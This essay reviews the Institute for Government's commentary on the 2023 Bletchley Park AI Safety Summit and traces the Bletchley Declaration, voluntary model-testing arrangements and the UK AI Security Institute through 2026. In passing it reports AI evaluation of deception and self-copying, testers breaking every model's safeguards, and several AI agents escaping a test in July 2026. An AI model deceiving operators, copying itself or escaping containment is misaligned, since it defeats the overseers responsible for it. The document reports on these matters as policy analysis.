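# The Institute for Government on the 2023 Bletchley Park AI Safety Summit

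## The summit and the four Institute for Government articles

The UK hosted the AI Safety Summit on 1 and 2 November 2023 at Bletchley Park, a British codebreaking site during the Second World War. The summit brought together governments, technology companies, academics and civil society groups. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, presented it as the world's first summit on AI safety. The attending governments agreed a joint statement, the Bletchley Declaration, and some also reached a voluntary understanding with AI companies about testing new models.

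Around those dates the Institute for Government (IfG), a British think tank that studies how well government works, published three comment articles and an explainer on the summit and British AI policy. In *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit is a bold gamble*, published six days before the summit opened, Matthew Gill (2023) credited the prime minister with attempting global leadership but doubted that he was well placed to exercise it. The week after the summit closed, Gill judged in *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit gamble paid off* that it had achieved its aims, "albeit narrow ones".

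### What kind of authority the IfG has

The IfG is an independent charity. According to Wikipedia's *Institute for Government*, it started in 2008 with about £15 million from the Gatsby Charitable Foundation, at the instigation of Lord Sainsbury, a former Labour science minister. It also works with companies on particular projects, such as its later research on AI in Whitehall, for which it held two private roundtables in partnership with Scott Logic, a software consultancy. None of the four 2023 articles names a sponsor.

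Most of the Institute for Government's (IfG) work concerns how the British state runs, including the civil service, public appointments, budgets and regulators. The authors' careers reflect this focus. Matthew Gill, who wrote two of the three comment articles alone and the third with Paul Shepley, ran the IfG's work on public bodies. His staff profile, *Matthew Gill*, lists more than five years as policy director of the British Business Bank, jobs at the Treasury, the Financial Services Authority and the Bank of England, a qualification as a chartered accountant and a doctorate in sociology. Shepley was an IfG data scientist who had studied how government shared data during the pandemic. Before joining the IfG, he lectured in geotechnical engineering at the University of Sheffield, according to the institute's *Paul Shepley*.

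Neither profile shows any research on AI systems. The two are worth listening to on whether ministers prepared a policy properly, whether regulators have the capacity to carry it out, and whether a prime minister near the end of his term can convene other leaders. But they have no special expertise on how fast AI models will improve or how dangerous they might become, and they don't claim any. Gill says outright that the future of AI is very uncertain. The closest either comes to subject knowledge is probably Gill's time after the financial crisis in prudential policy, the branch of financial regulation concerned with keeping banks from failing, where people have to think about rare and expensive disasters.

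### Why Sunak called the summit

ChatGPT had been public for about half a year when plans for the summit took shape. In March 2023 a group of AI experts called for a six-month pause in development. In May hundreds of AI executives, including the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, signed a statement saying that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Week's *Rishi Sunak’s gambit* cites both letters as evidence of a pressing need for the summit. Sunak met the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic on 24 May, according to the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023). Two weeks later, during a visit to Washington, he announced that Britain would host a summit. Silicon UK's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) reports that he had agreed the plan with President Biden.

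Matt Clifford, a technology investor who organised the summit as one of Sunak's two representatives, explained the timing to a UK Parliament committee. He said that investment in AI over the previous 18 months had been extraordinary, that consumers and businesses already had powerful systems, and that the technology was at "an inflection point". Gill suspected political motives as well. He thought Sunak, with perhaps less than a year left in office, might have seen AI as his best chance of a legacy and a welcome distraction from problems at home. But Gill also thought Sunak was sincere, since a summit on AI was unlikely to win many votes.

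Sunak set out his case on 26 October at the Royal Society in London. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) began by calling himself "unashamedly optimistic" about technology and described a visit that morning to Moorfields Eye Hospital, where staff were building an AI model. LBC's *Rishi Sunak warns AI safety should be world priority alongside pandemics* (2023) reported that he warned AI could make chemical or biological weapons easier to build and said reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a global priority. According to Gill, Sunak also listed cyber-attacks, disinformation, fraud and child sexual abuse among the risks, but told his audience that there was no cause for alarm yet.

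He announced two things that mattered for the following week: a British AI Safety Institute (AISI), which would evaluate new kinds of AI, and a proposal for a global panel of experts modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science for governments. He was more reserved about domestic law, saying that Britain would not "rush to regulate". The same day, the government published a discussion paper on the risks, which drew partly on intelligence assessments, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously* (2023).

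### The objectives and the meaning of "frontier AI"

The UK government had published five objectives for the summit on 4 September:

- a shared understanding of the risks of frontier AI and of the need to act on them
- a process for continued international collaboration, including support for national and international frameworks
- safety measures that individual organisations ought to adopt
- areas for joint research, such as the evaluation of models' capabilities and new standards
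- a demonstration of how safe development would let people use AI for good around the world

These aims are modest. A meeting could satisfy most of them by producing an agreed text and a date for the next meeting, so to say that the summit met its aims, as the IfG does, is to claim fairly little. Privately, the organisers wanted more concrete results. According to The Week's *Will Rishi Sunak's AI summit be a success?*, an insider told the *Financial Times* that these included the creation of AISI, the name of the next host country and an international panel to study AI's evolving risks.

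The definition of "frontier AI" set the summit's scope. The UK government's introductory guide, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), defined it as "highly capable general-purpose AI models" that can do a wide variety of tasks and match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. The UK government's *Frontier AI* (2023), the discussion paper that accompanied Sunak's speech, gives mainly large language models as examples, such as those behind ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Bard. Because the definition compares models with the best current ones instead of a fixed threshold, what counts as frontier AI changes each time a company releases a better one. Officials also allowed for some narrow systems, built for a single task, if these had dangerous capabilities.

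Within that field the guide identifies two kinds of risk. Misuse means someone with bad intentions gets help from AI, for instance with a biological or cyber-attack. Loss of control means an advanced system acts against the values and intentions of the people it is supposed to serve. Misinformation, bias, discrimination and mass automation fell outside the main agenda. The government accepted that these harms were real but thought they were better handled in other forums, including the OECD, the Council of Europe, the G7's Hiroshima AI Process and national policymaking.

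IfG staff usually wrote about what they called general purpose AI, a wider category than frontier AI. *Artificial intelligence: definitions and implications for public services*, a companion IfG explainer, places it on a continuum from narrow AI, such as a program that plays chess, to artificial general intelligence, which might surpass the human brain. General purpose AI lies between the two and consists of systems trained on broad data that people can apply to many purposes. Frontier AI is the most advanced part of that category. The distinction matters because a model far from the frontier can replace a call centre's staff, and the IfG's advice on domestic policy is largely about effects of that sort.

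### The guest list and the complaints

Clifford limited the summit to about 100 people, citing the size of the venue and the wish for a focused discussion. He said the places would be split roughly equally among cabinet ministers, company chief executives, academics and civil society, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’* (2023). The UK government's *Nations and AI experts convene for day one* (2023) listed the United States, China, France, Italy, Japan and Singapore among the confirmed countries. The American vice-president, Kamala Harris, and the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, attended. The French president and the German chancellor did not, which the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) called notable. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Samsung, Sony, OpenAI and Elon Musk's new company xAI also attended, according to The Irish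 News' *Who is and is not coming to the AI Safety Summit* (2023).

In his first article, written before the summit, Gill reported criticism of "a narrow cast list and a doom-laden focus on hypothetical future risks", and noted that Harris had confirmed her attendance only that day and von der Leyen was still undecided. Chatham House's *The UK AI summit can succeed by generating momentum for effective governance* (2023) recalls that some critics had objected as early as June that the summit added another process to a crowded field, although Chatham House itself thought the focus on frontier AI set this one apart.

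The complaint about the summit's "narrow cast list" was only partly justified. Organisers did not invite the Trades Union Congress (TUC), the federation of British unions, and Isabel Hardman observed in *The Spectator* that this let the unions portray Sunak as uninterested in what AI would do to jobs and workers' rights. But the UK government's list of confirmed organisations includes the AI Now Institute and the Algorithmic Justice League, two American groups known for criticising the harm that AI already does, as well as bodies that work on extreme risks, such as the Alignment Research Center. The list doesn't show who got to speak at the summit or for how long.

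The UK government responded to those left out of the summit with 24 side events. It reported that participants broadly agreed with the frontier risks on the agenda but also raised deepfakes, bias, discrimination, fraud and job losses. The government warned that it had not tested for consensus, so its summary is only weak evidence of agreement. The four official partner events took place between 11 and 25 October, more than a month after ministers had published the summit's objectives. By then the subject of the summit was settled, although participants could still add to the discussion.

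Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body that studies AI's effects on society and was invited to the summit, told PoliticsHome that the event was a major opportunity but largely concerned "models that don't exist yet". Lionel Tarassenko, a professor of electrical engineering, argued in the University of Oxford's *Expert Comment* (2023) that extrapolation is so inexact that its results are often no better than random, and he therefore expected little from thinking about the long term. But if nobody can extrapolate reliably, nobody can be confident that future models will be harmless either, and a government that waits for them to exist will have little time to prepare.

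A better defence of the narrow agenda is that other institutions already covered the rest. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a later analysis from the defence and security think tank RUSI, argues that Bletchley was unique because it took seriously the possibility that the leading companies would succeed in building artificial general intelligence, and that it complemented the broader work under way at the UN, the OECD and elsewhere. The two complaints were also closely connected, because once the government had decided that mass automation belonged in other forums, it had little reason to invite the people who represent workers.

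### The four texts

Three of the four texts are signed comment pieces, in which the IfG says its writers "set out their views" on what government gets right and wrong. Journalists tend to attribute such views to the institute itself. The Week, for example, reported that "the Institute for Government" had concluded that the summit was a gamble. This shorthand is fair enough if readers remember that both verdicts on the summit are Gill's, and that the move from "gamble" to "paid off" is one analyst revising his view after two weeks of news.

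*Rishi Sunak's AI summit is a bold gamble* was published on 26 October 2023, the day of the Royal Society speech. Gill asks whether Sunak was right to try to lead the world's response to AI, and whether a hastily organised summit could set a coordinated response in motion. He gives a conditional yes, saying the gamble would have paid off if the UK was at the forefront of an IPCC-style international network that set the global agenda in three years' time, a period that ended in October 2026.

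In the second comment article, *Government – and society – must be ready to adapt to artificial intelligence*, Gill and Shepley (2023) ask what the government should do at home while the summit deals with international risk and regulation. They discuss Sunak's speech and treat the summit as still to come, so the article dates from between 26 October and the end of that month. They conclude that no government can halt the technology, so ministers should put much more effort into preparing the country for it in at least five areas, including misinformation, jobs and individual rights.

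The Institute for Government's explainer, *Artificial intelligence: how is the government approaching regulation?*, dates from the same few days. It cites a web page consulted on 27 October, and it too treats the summit as a future event, which the UK "will host". It may have come out slightly before the second comment article, since it sits lower in the Institute's *Regulation* listing, which seems to run from newest to oldest. The IfG includes it among Shepley's work. It covers which British departments and regulators are responsible for AI, how the government's 2023 white paper proposed to coordinate them, and how this compares with the plans of the EU and the United States. It mentions the summit in only half a sentence and gives no verdict on it. Its assessment of British regulation is cautious: policy so far was tentative, the guidance came from many bodies in many layers, and it was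 unclear whether the proposed central functions would be strong enough to hold the system together.

Gill refers to "last week's" summit in *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off*, so he wrote it in the week beginning 6 November. He thought the summit had delivered. The announcements seemed to him to be at the upper end of what anyone could plausibly have expected two weeks earlier, and he called the summit "a brief success" for Sunak. He also warned that British influence in AI might already have peaked.

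## The Bletchley Declaration, the testing arrangement and the AI Safety Institute

In his verdict on the summit, Gill separated the "warm words" of the Bletchley Declaration from five "concrete announcements" that came with it:

- an agreement that governments would test AI models and that developers would submit their models to testing
- AISI as a permanent body, which would work with a similar American one
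- the international panel of experts that Sunak had proposed the week before
- a "State of the Science" report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, which the panel would support
- a series of further summits in other countries

The panel, the report and the further summits provided for more study and talks. The testing arrangement and the AI Safety Institute were meant to change what happens to a model before its public release, so they are a better measure of how concrete the summit's results were.

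### What the countries declared

Twenty-eight countries and the European Union agreed the declaration on 1 November. The countries included the United States, China, India, Brazil, Saudi Arabia, Nigeria, Kenya and Ukraine. Gill wrote that "summit participants" had signed it, which is slightly imprecise because companies and civil society groups took part in the summit but were not parties to the declaration. Axios' *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* (2023) says that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta also signed, but the official documents list those companies only under the following day's testing arrangement.

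The signatories agreed that the most powerful models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether intended or not. They were concerned about the two dangers on the summit's agenda, misuse and loss of control, and worried most about cybersecurity, biotechnology and the possibility that AI would amplify disinformation. They also mentioned bias, privacy and fairness, which the agenda had mostly left to other forums.

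The signatories made modest commitments. They agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, and each country would develop policies in proportion to them, cooperating where appropriate and accepting that national approaches might differ. They would also support an international research network and meet again in 2024. They declared that companies building unusually powerful systems had a particularly strong responsibility for making them safe, but didn't specify how anyone would enforce it.

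None of this is binding. The declaration is a political statement that no parliament had to ratify, and it provides for no inspections or penalties. A government could have done almost nothing for a year without clearly breaking it. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) reports that several participants thought voluntary commitments would eventually need a legal footing. It also records a suggestion that governments might in some circumstances presume a model dangerous until its developer had proved it safe. The participants left these ideas for later summits. Gill's phrase "warm words" fairly describes the declaration's undertakings, but it fits less well the bleak diagnosis that the US and Chinese governments had both accepted.

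### What the companies promised

A smaller group met on 2 November to discuss testing. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's statement on that session, lists Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. It also lists the companies Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI.

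China, whose invitation had caused the most controversy, took no part in the only agreement about testing models, and neither did any Chinese developer. The statement gives no reason, but the tests were to cover national security, and the governments spoke of working with others that had "aligned interests". India and Brazil, which had joined the declaration the day before, took no part either.

In the chair's statement, the companies joined the governments in recognising the importance of collaborating on testing the next generation of models. They also acknowledged that developers have a responsibility to devise and carry out safety tests. The statement contains no promise by developers to submit their models to testing, although Gill summarised the arrangement that way. Only the governments made specific plans, which were to invest in public testing capacity, share results with one another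 where they safely could, and work towards common standards.

Gill overstated the text of the arrangement but reasonably paraphrased the chair's summary, which British officials published the same day. According to the summary, the companies agreed to "support the next iteration of their models to undergo appropriate independent evaluation", and the UK welcomed commitments to let AISI test models before release. The quoted commitment is still weaker than Gill's wording, because it covers only the next iteration and doesn't specify who decides which tests are appropriate. Neither document specifies how long before release the testers should receive a model, how much of its inner workings they may see, or what should happen if they find something dangerous.

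The UK government presented the outcome as a move away from leaving companies solely responsible for determining whether their models are safe. Axios quoted Sunak as saying that "we shouldn't rely on them to mark their own homework". Governments would do some of the testing, but companies still decided whether to submit their models.

Another part of the chair's statement mattered a great deal three years later. Governments recognised a growing role in making sure that outsiders evaluate frontier models "developed within their countries", working with other governments as appropriate. Since most of the listed companies were American, this gave the US government the leading role. A country where people only used a model was still responsible for protecting its citizens, and it could hope to see the test results if the developer's government thought sharing them was safe. Britain wanted to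 test American models before their release, but the arrangement gave it no right to do so.

### How a taskforce became AISI

Markson (2023), in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute*, traces AISI to a team that the government set up in April 2023 as the AI Foundation Model Taskforce. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became its chair in June, and in September it became the Frontier AI Taskforce. On 2 November ministers turned it into AISI, which kept the same chair and advisers and had the existing researchers as its core. The announcement at the summit was therefore partly a change of name, but it also made a temporary team permanent.

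Besides its safety work, the taskforce was also meant to find new uses for AI in public services and strengthen Britain's AI industry and research. Those two jobs stayed in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) as policy work. The new body therefore did not take on the work closest to what the IfG was urging at the time, preparing the country for AI's effects.

In the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the founding paper, ministers gave AISI three functions. It would evaluate advanced AI systems, looking at four areas to begin with:

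- abilities that could help an attacker, for example with cybercrime or biological weapons
- effects on society, including manipulation, bias and discrimination
- the strength of the safeguards that are supposed to prevent misuse
- behaviour that could lead to loss of control, such as deceiving human operators or making copies of itself

AISI would also do basic safety research, preferably on questions that companies and universities were neglecting. It would pass information between companies, governments, researchers and the public on a voluntary basis. Competition law and commercial secrecy limit what rival firms can tell one another, and officials thought AISI could be a trusted intermediary.

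The paper says that AISI "is not a regulator". It can't license a model, block its release or fine its developer. Ministers also ruled out a softer form of approval, so AISI would not declare any system safe or bear responsibility for a company's decision to release one. The reason was partly scientific. A test can show that a model is able to do something dangerous, but it can't show that the model is unable to, because the testers may have asked in the wrong way. The methods therefore could not have supported a government safety certificate. The arrangement also suited the prime minister, who had just said that Britain would not rush to regulate.

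AISI's funding was more secure than its access to AI models. The taskforce had started with £100 million, which ministers said was more than any other country was spending on AI safety. They said AISI would receive the equivalent of the taskforce's 2024–25 budget every year until the end of the decade, as long as it could show that it still needed the money. It also got priority use of publicly funded supercomputers, including the Isambard-AI machine in Bristol. According to the founding paper, AISI's work would depend on access to frontier systems. The leading companies had pledged priority access to the taskforce, but the paper committed the government only to "seek" the same for AISI.

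### Whether the United States upstaged it

Kamala Harris announced a US AI Safety Institute on 1 November, the day before Sunak formally launched the UK's. *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2*, from the American think tank CSIS, counts the two institutes together as one of the summit's major tangible outcomes. Gill mentioned a debate about whether the US had upstaged the UK, and cited a *Financial Times* item whose headline said that America was a friend and was not trying to do so. He thought the "assertive positioning" of the United States before the summit could have made Britain look lightweight.

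The British complaint about who came first is weak. Sunak had announced AISI on 26 October, and its researchers were already at work. The Americans also agreed straight away to cooperate. Their commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, promised in the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* that the two institutes would work "in lockstep". The institutes signed an agreement the following April and then ran several joint tests, according to *Our First Year*, by AISI's director, Ilott, and its chief technology officer, Leung.

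The worry was more justified as a concern about power. Once the US government had its own testers, an American company that wanted a government to examine its model would have less need of British testers.

### Three years of testing

That problem appeared within six months. *Politico* reported in April 2024 that OpenAI and Meta were about to release new models without letting AISI test them first, and that only Google DeepMind had allowed anything close to pre-release testing. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, had said on launch day that Meta looked forward to working with AISI, but he told *Politico* that the company's main relationship was with the American institute and that companies couldn't jump through hoops in every jurisdiction.

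Access improved later that year. The British and American institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release. Ilott and Leung reported that by its first anniversary AISI had evaluated 16 models and worked with OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. That total doesn't measure how well the companies kept to the testing arrangement, because AISI also regularly evaluates publicly available models.

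AISI's staff test a model in several ways. They run automated tests with hundreds of questions to gauge its abilities quickly. Specialists in a particular threat then work through realistic scenarios with it. In what AISI calls human uplift studies, people such as novices or computer science students attempt part of a harmful task with AI's help, and researchers measure how much difference the help makes. AISI keeps some of the results secret because they contain sensitive material, which makes its record hard for outsiders to judge.

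The government renamed the AI Safety Institute (AISI) the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025 and changed its remit. Ministers said it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as cyber-attacks, chemical and biological weapons and crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The founding paper had included bias and discrimination in one of its four priorities for evaluation. AISI's early agenda had partly addressed the complaint by critics in 2023 that the summit neglected the harm AI was already doing, but the new remit dropped much of that work.

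AISI published some test results in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025. The models it tested could complete about half of its apprentice-level hacking tasks, up from roughly a tenth at the start of 2024. Its testers also found a way around the safeguards of every system they examined, though this was getting harder. One model took them about ten minutes to break, and another, released six months later, took more than seven hours. Such measurements help the government decide how worried to be, and companies can use the weaknesses that testers find to repair their safeguards before release. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, cite DSIT's annual accounts for 2025–26, which report that AISI had identified dozens of vulnerabilities in tests before release. That total does not show how serious the weaknesses were or whether any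 company delayed a model because of them.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri say ten other countries have set up organisations similar to AISI, and they credit AISI with attracting technical talent to government despite paying less than industry. *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that AISI is still the best-funded government body that regularly tests frontier models.

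In November 2024 Ilott and Leung welcomed a government plan to establish AISI by act of Parliament, which they called a critical step towards the power and independence it needed. Two years later no such act exists, and the page for *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) still describes AISI as a research organisation within DSIT.

### When a company declines

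On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, a model for cybersecurity and the life sciences, to a limited set of approved organisations. AISI had not tested it. Jones (2026) reports in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that this was the first time the company had bypassed the British testers, although American vetting organisations had received the model. In the same week AISI did test OpenAI's newest model, Astra, whose cyber capability OpenAI itself rated "critical". The government's public response to Anthropic was mild, with the Cabinet Office saying that AISI continued to collaborate closely with its industry partners, including Anthropic.

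It is unclear how freely Anthropic chose to withhold Mythos 5.1 from the UK's safety testing body. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, writes that the company "declined to submit" the model, and describes British fears that only the US government would review frontier AI. But Anthropic had reason to be careful with its own government. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, notes that in June the United States temporarily restricted exports of the previous Mythos model, which cut off foreign users. Anthropic said that only American organisations could use Mythos 5.1 for the time being, and that it was working with the US government to widen access to partners at home and abroad.

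Pressure from Washington became explicit later that month. On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *Politico* reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to withhold these models from AISI until American officials had examined them. According to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), the White House wanted to ensure American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners. Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) quotes a senior official who gave a blunter reason: "they're American companies". It is hard to call the request a breach of the Bletchley arrangement, because the governments there had agreed that each would see to the testing of models developed in its own country, and had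 left cooperation with the others to be arranged as appropriate.

The request lasted 17 days. On 11 October the *Telegraph* reported that the Trump administration had reversed it, and The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) interpreted the change as a softer American stance on international work on AI safety. Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, had reportedly lobbied for the reversal. He was "very confident" that AISI would be able to test the latest models, but he told Bloomberg that Britain had to be "clear-eyed" about whether the access would last, because it relied on "someone else's technology".

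The leading American companies seem to have cooperated for most of the time between late 2024 and the summer of 2026, which is more than a sceptic could have expected from the wording they accepted at Bletchley. But the access they gave was voluntary, and when it stopped, Britain could only ask them to restore it. Members of Parliament had begun to worry about this before the White House intervened. In a letter of 4 September, published as the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, asked Narayan whether the companies' voluntary commitments were still sufficient. She was writing about a different failure, the escape of several OpenAI agents from a test in July.

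The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which a cross-party group of MPs published on 18 November, says that AISI's work is "invaluable" but that voluntary cooperation "does not guarantee access to new models before release". No statute allows AISI to demand that access. The MPs also noted that most developers of the most advanced models are headquartered in the United States and China, outside British jurisdiction. Parliament could make testing a condition of offering a model in Britain. That would give AISI leverage over companies that want British customers, but it would not have covered Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had released only to organisations in the United States.

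## Whether the summit succeeded and gave the UK lasting influence

Gill judged the summit by two standards. In October 2023 he made success depend on whether Britain was leading international work on AI three years later. In November he mainly asked whether Sunak had got what he wanted from the two days at Bletchley Park. The November headline, that the gamble had paid off, is stronger than Gill's argument, because he could not yet know whether Britain would meet the October standard and gave reasons for thinking that it wouldn't.

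### Success on the summit's own terms

Gill argues that the summit was a success because important people came, China's presence did no damage, the coverage was optimistic, and the announcements were about as good as anyone could have expected.

Gill was right about attendance. Harris and von der Leyen came after some last-minute doubt, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk also attended. In October Gill had questioned whether Sunak had the stature to convene such people, and their arrival settled that worry. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre who attended the first day, made the most favourable case for the summit in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*. He found a wide range of expert views there, but conceded that the discussion needed far more than a hundred people and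 that countries such as Nigeria and Brazil would want a greater say.

*The Bletchley Park artificial intelligence summit*, from Australia's Lowy Institute, was harsher. It described the joint appearance on stage of the American commerce secretary and China's vice-minister of science as a good sign but hardly new, since all 193 members of UNESCO had adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI in 2021.

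On China, Gill claimed only that Sunak "appears to have ridden out the controversy". His evidence was that Musk had called Chinese involvement "essential", but this is weak because, by Gill's own account, Sunak had asked for Musk's approval. Sunak gave a better reason for inviting China when he said in his Royal Society speech that a serious AI strategy had to at least try to engage all the leading AI powers. Martin added that excluding China would have done nothing to slow its AI development.

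Liz Truss, Sunak's predecessor, had objected in a letter that no reasonable person expected China to keep to anything agreed at such a summit. A commentary in the South China Morning Post conceded that she might be right but still praised the decision to invite China. It also reported that Chinese officials attended on both days, but the organisers did not invite them to a meeting on AI's safety and security risks. China's presence may have done little damage partly because the hosts kept its officials out of the more sensitive discussions.

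### The coverage and a misplaced quotation

Gill's premise about optimistic coverage depends on a quotation that he attributes to two different sources. The quoted sentence says that the overarching risk of AI is "a loss of trust in and trustworthiness of this technology", which would deny people its benefits. In his October article, Gill correctly credits it to the UK government's discussion paper on frontier AI, where it appears in the introduction. According to its opening note, the paper does not represent government policy. In November, Gill attributes the sentence to Sunak and cites the Royal Society speech, which does not contain it.

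The mistake matters because Gill used the quotation to explain why Sunak would be pleased. If the prime minister thought that lost trust was the main danger, television news about driverless cars and cancer cures would have felt like a clear win. But in the speech, Sunak covered the benefits only briefly before saying that the responsible course was to address people's fears "head on" and going through weapons, crime and loss of control. He also said that the speech in his heart was the one about opportunities, and he promised the public peace of mind. Gill's guess about his mood is still plausible, but it needs different evidence.

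Not all the coverage was cheerful. Martin recalled a newspaper headline that had Sunak telling people not to be alarmist about AI while admitting it could be as dangerous as nuclear war. He also quoted a political correspondent who called the prime minister's interview with Musk "one of the maddest events I've ever covered".

That interview was Gill's main reservation about the summit. Sunak questioned Musk on Musk's own social media platform and did not challenge his claims that work would become optional and that AI would replace human friendship. Gill thought this might seem to devalue the office of prime minister, and he questioned whether Downing Street needed to let Musk frame so much of the conversation. Martin, who admired the summit, called the decision to hold the interview "silly". The interview didn't affect what governments agreed, so it counts against Sunak's judgment more than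 against the summit.

### How much the announcements were worth

Gill thought that the announcements were at the upper end of what had seemed plausible two weeks earlier, and "so they should be chalked up as a success". The Lowy Institute's author judged them by what they added to existing agreements, and considered the Bletchley Declaration a jumble of platitudes that went no further than the principles already agreed at UNESCO and the OECD. The author thought the testing arrangement might have more substance, but only if it began working in time and the companies genuinely cooperated.

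IPPR's *UK's global AI summit risks being viewed as missed opportunity by history* (2023) criticises the summit's aims as too narrow. The week before the summit, IPPR, a left-leaning British think tank, warned that a global scientific body would be no substitute for national supervisors with statutory powers. It wanted Britain to set up an "Advanced AI Monitoring Hub" to examine how companies were deploying AI and detect harms early, much as financial regulators watch banks. Carsten Jung, an IPPR economist, argued that self-regulation had already failed in finance and social media. He objected to the aims themselves, so Gill's finding that the summit achieved them does not rebut his criticism.

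Martin's account also raises a doubt about whether the summit fully achieved even its first aim, a shared understanding of the risks. Governments agreed a text about the risks, but participants still disagreed about which ones deserved the effort. Martin described "a very polite but fundamental disagreement" running through the discussions. Some participants feared human extinction, while others, including Meta's delegation, thought the downsides fairly mild. Martin placed himself between these groups, among what he called the "securo-pragmatists", who see AI as a series of separate and manageable problems, from disinformation to cyber-attacks. He worried that governments would repeat an error from the early internet, when they prepared for a "Cyber Pearl Harbor" and neglected the ordinary software flaws that criminals and spies then exploited.

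Beating expectations is weak evidence that a summit achieved anything. Expectations were low because the organisers had little time and the guest list was in doubt, and an event can easily exceed low expectations without changing what any government or company does. Sunak had also announced the AI Safety Institute and proposed an expert panel only days before, so part of the package was already known.

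It is fairer to compare the summit with what would have happened without it. Martin tried to do this, arguing that the alternative was no summit at all, since Britain had not displaced a better host. He thought the dates set for further meetings mattered because bureaucracies, including large companies, work to deadlines. But his claim that the alternative was "nothing" is too strong, because the White House had already obtained voluntary commitments from leading AI firms, and President Biden signed a detailed executive order on AI days before the summit.

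The better evidence for Gill's verdict came later, when governments held the promised summits, Bengio's team wrote the promised report, and several countries set up institutes like Britain's. Some of that might have happened anyway, but Bengio's team at least traces the report's mandate directly to Bletchley.

### Why British influence might already have peaked

Gill was optimistic about the summit but not about Britain's long-term position. South Korea and France were about to host the next summits. Most of the leading AI firms were American, and China had more economic power than Britain, so he thought the UK had little chance of leading the development of a regime that included both the US and China. Other governments had "humoured as much as embraced" British ambitions, and he was not sure they would do so again.

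In his account, Brexit allowed Britain to offer a more flexible alternative to the EU's rules, but that alternative would have less influence because Britain no longer belonged to the larger market. Chatham House, the foreign affairs think tank, had explained in October 2023 that technology companies often adopt the EU's strict standards to gain access to its consumers, which experts call the Brussels effect. A "London effect" would have to rely, at least initially, on Britain's ability to bring people together and set an example.

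The Lowy Institute article was blunter, saying that the United States did not see Britain as a relevant partner, that Australia was almost alone in still deferring to London, and that Biden's executive order had pre-empted the summit. Martin saw the same order as a superpower hurrying to respond to a smaller country's initiative. The timing fits both explanations. An order of that length probably took months to draft, so the summit could have hastened it but is unlikely to have caused it.

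Gill also doubted that diplomacy mattered as much as the diplomats supposed. He argued that technical and commercial forces were driving AI and that governments were "still playing catch-up". He concluded that Britain should aim for "an influential and constructive seat at the table", a much lower standard than he had set in October.

### The secretariat and the expert panel

The deadline for Gill's October test was 26 October 2026. To pass, Britain had to be at the forefront of a network and secretariat that resembled the IPCC and set the global agenda.

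Britain meets the secretariat part of the test, which is the easiest to check. The State of the Science report commissioned at Bletchley became the International AI Safety Report, a synthesis of research on the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI and how to manage those risks. In the second edition, published in February 2026, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) credit a secretariat of nine people from AISI and five from Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. The British government commissioned the report, according to *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, by the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report. The Crown owns the copyright, and the contact address for questions is at DSIT.

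The report resembles the IPCC more loosely. Governments are members of the IPCC, and their delegates approve its summaries line by line, which is slow but makes the findings hard for those governments to disown. Bengio's writers had full discretion over their text. An advisory panel nominated by 29 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN gave only technical feedback, and neither the panel nor the writers endorse any policy. This arrangement gave the writers speed and independence, but it does not commit any government to their findings.

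This is still close to Sunak's proposal for a global panel, nominated by the countries and organisations at the summit, that would publish a report on the state of AI science. China nominated a member. The United States does not appear on the list, although Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and other American companies reviewed the report.

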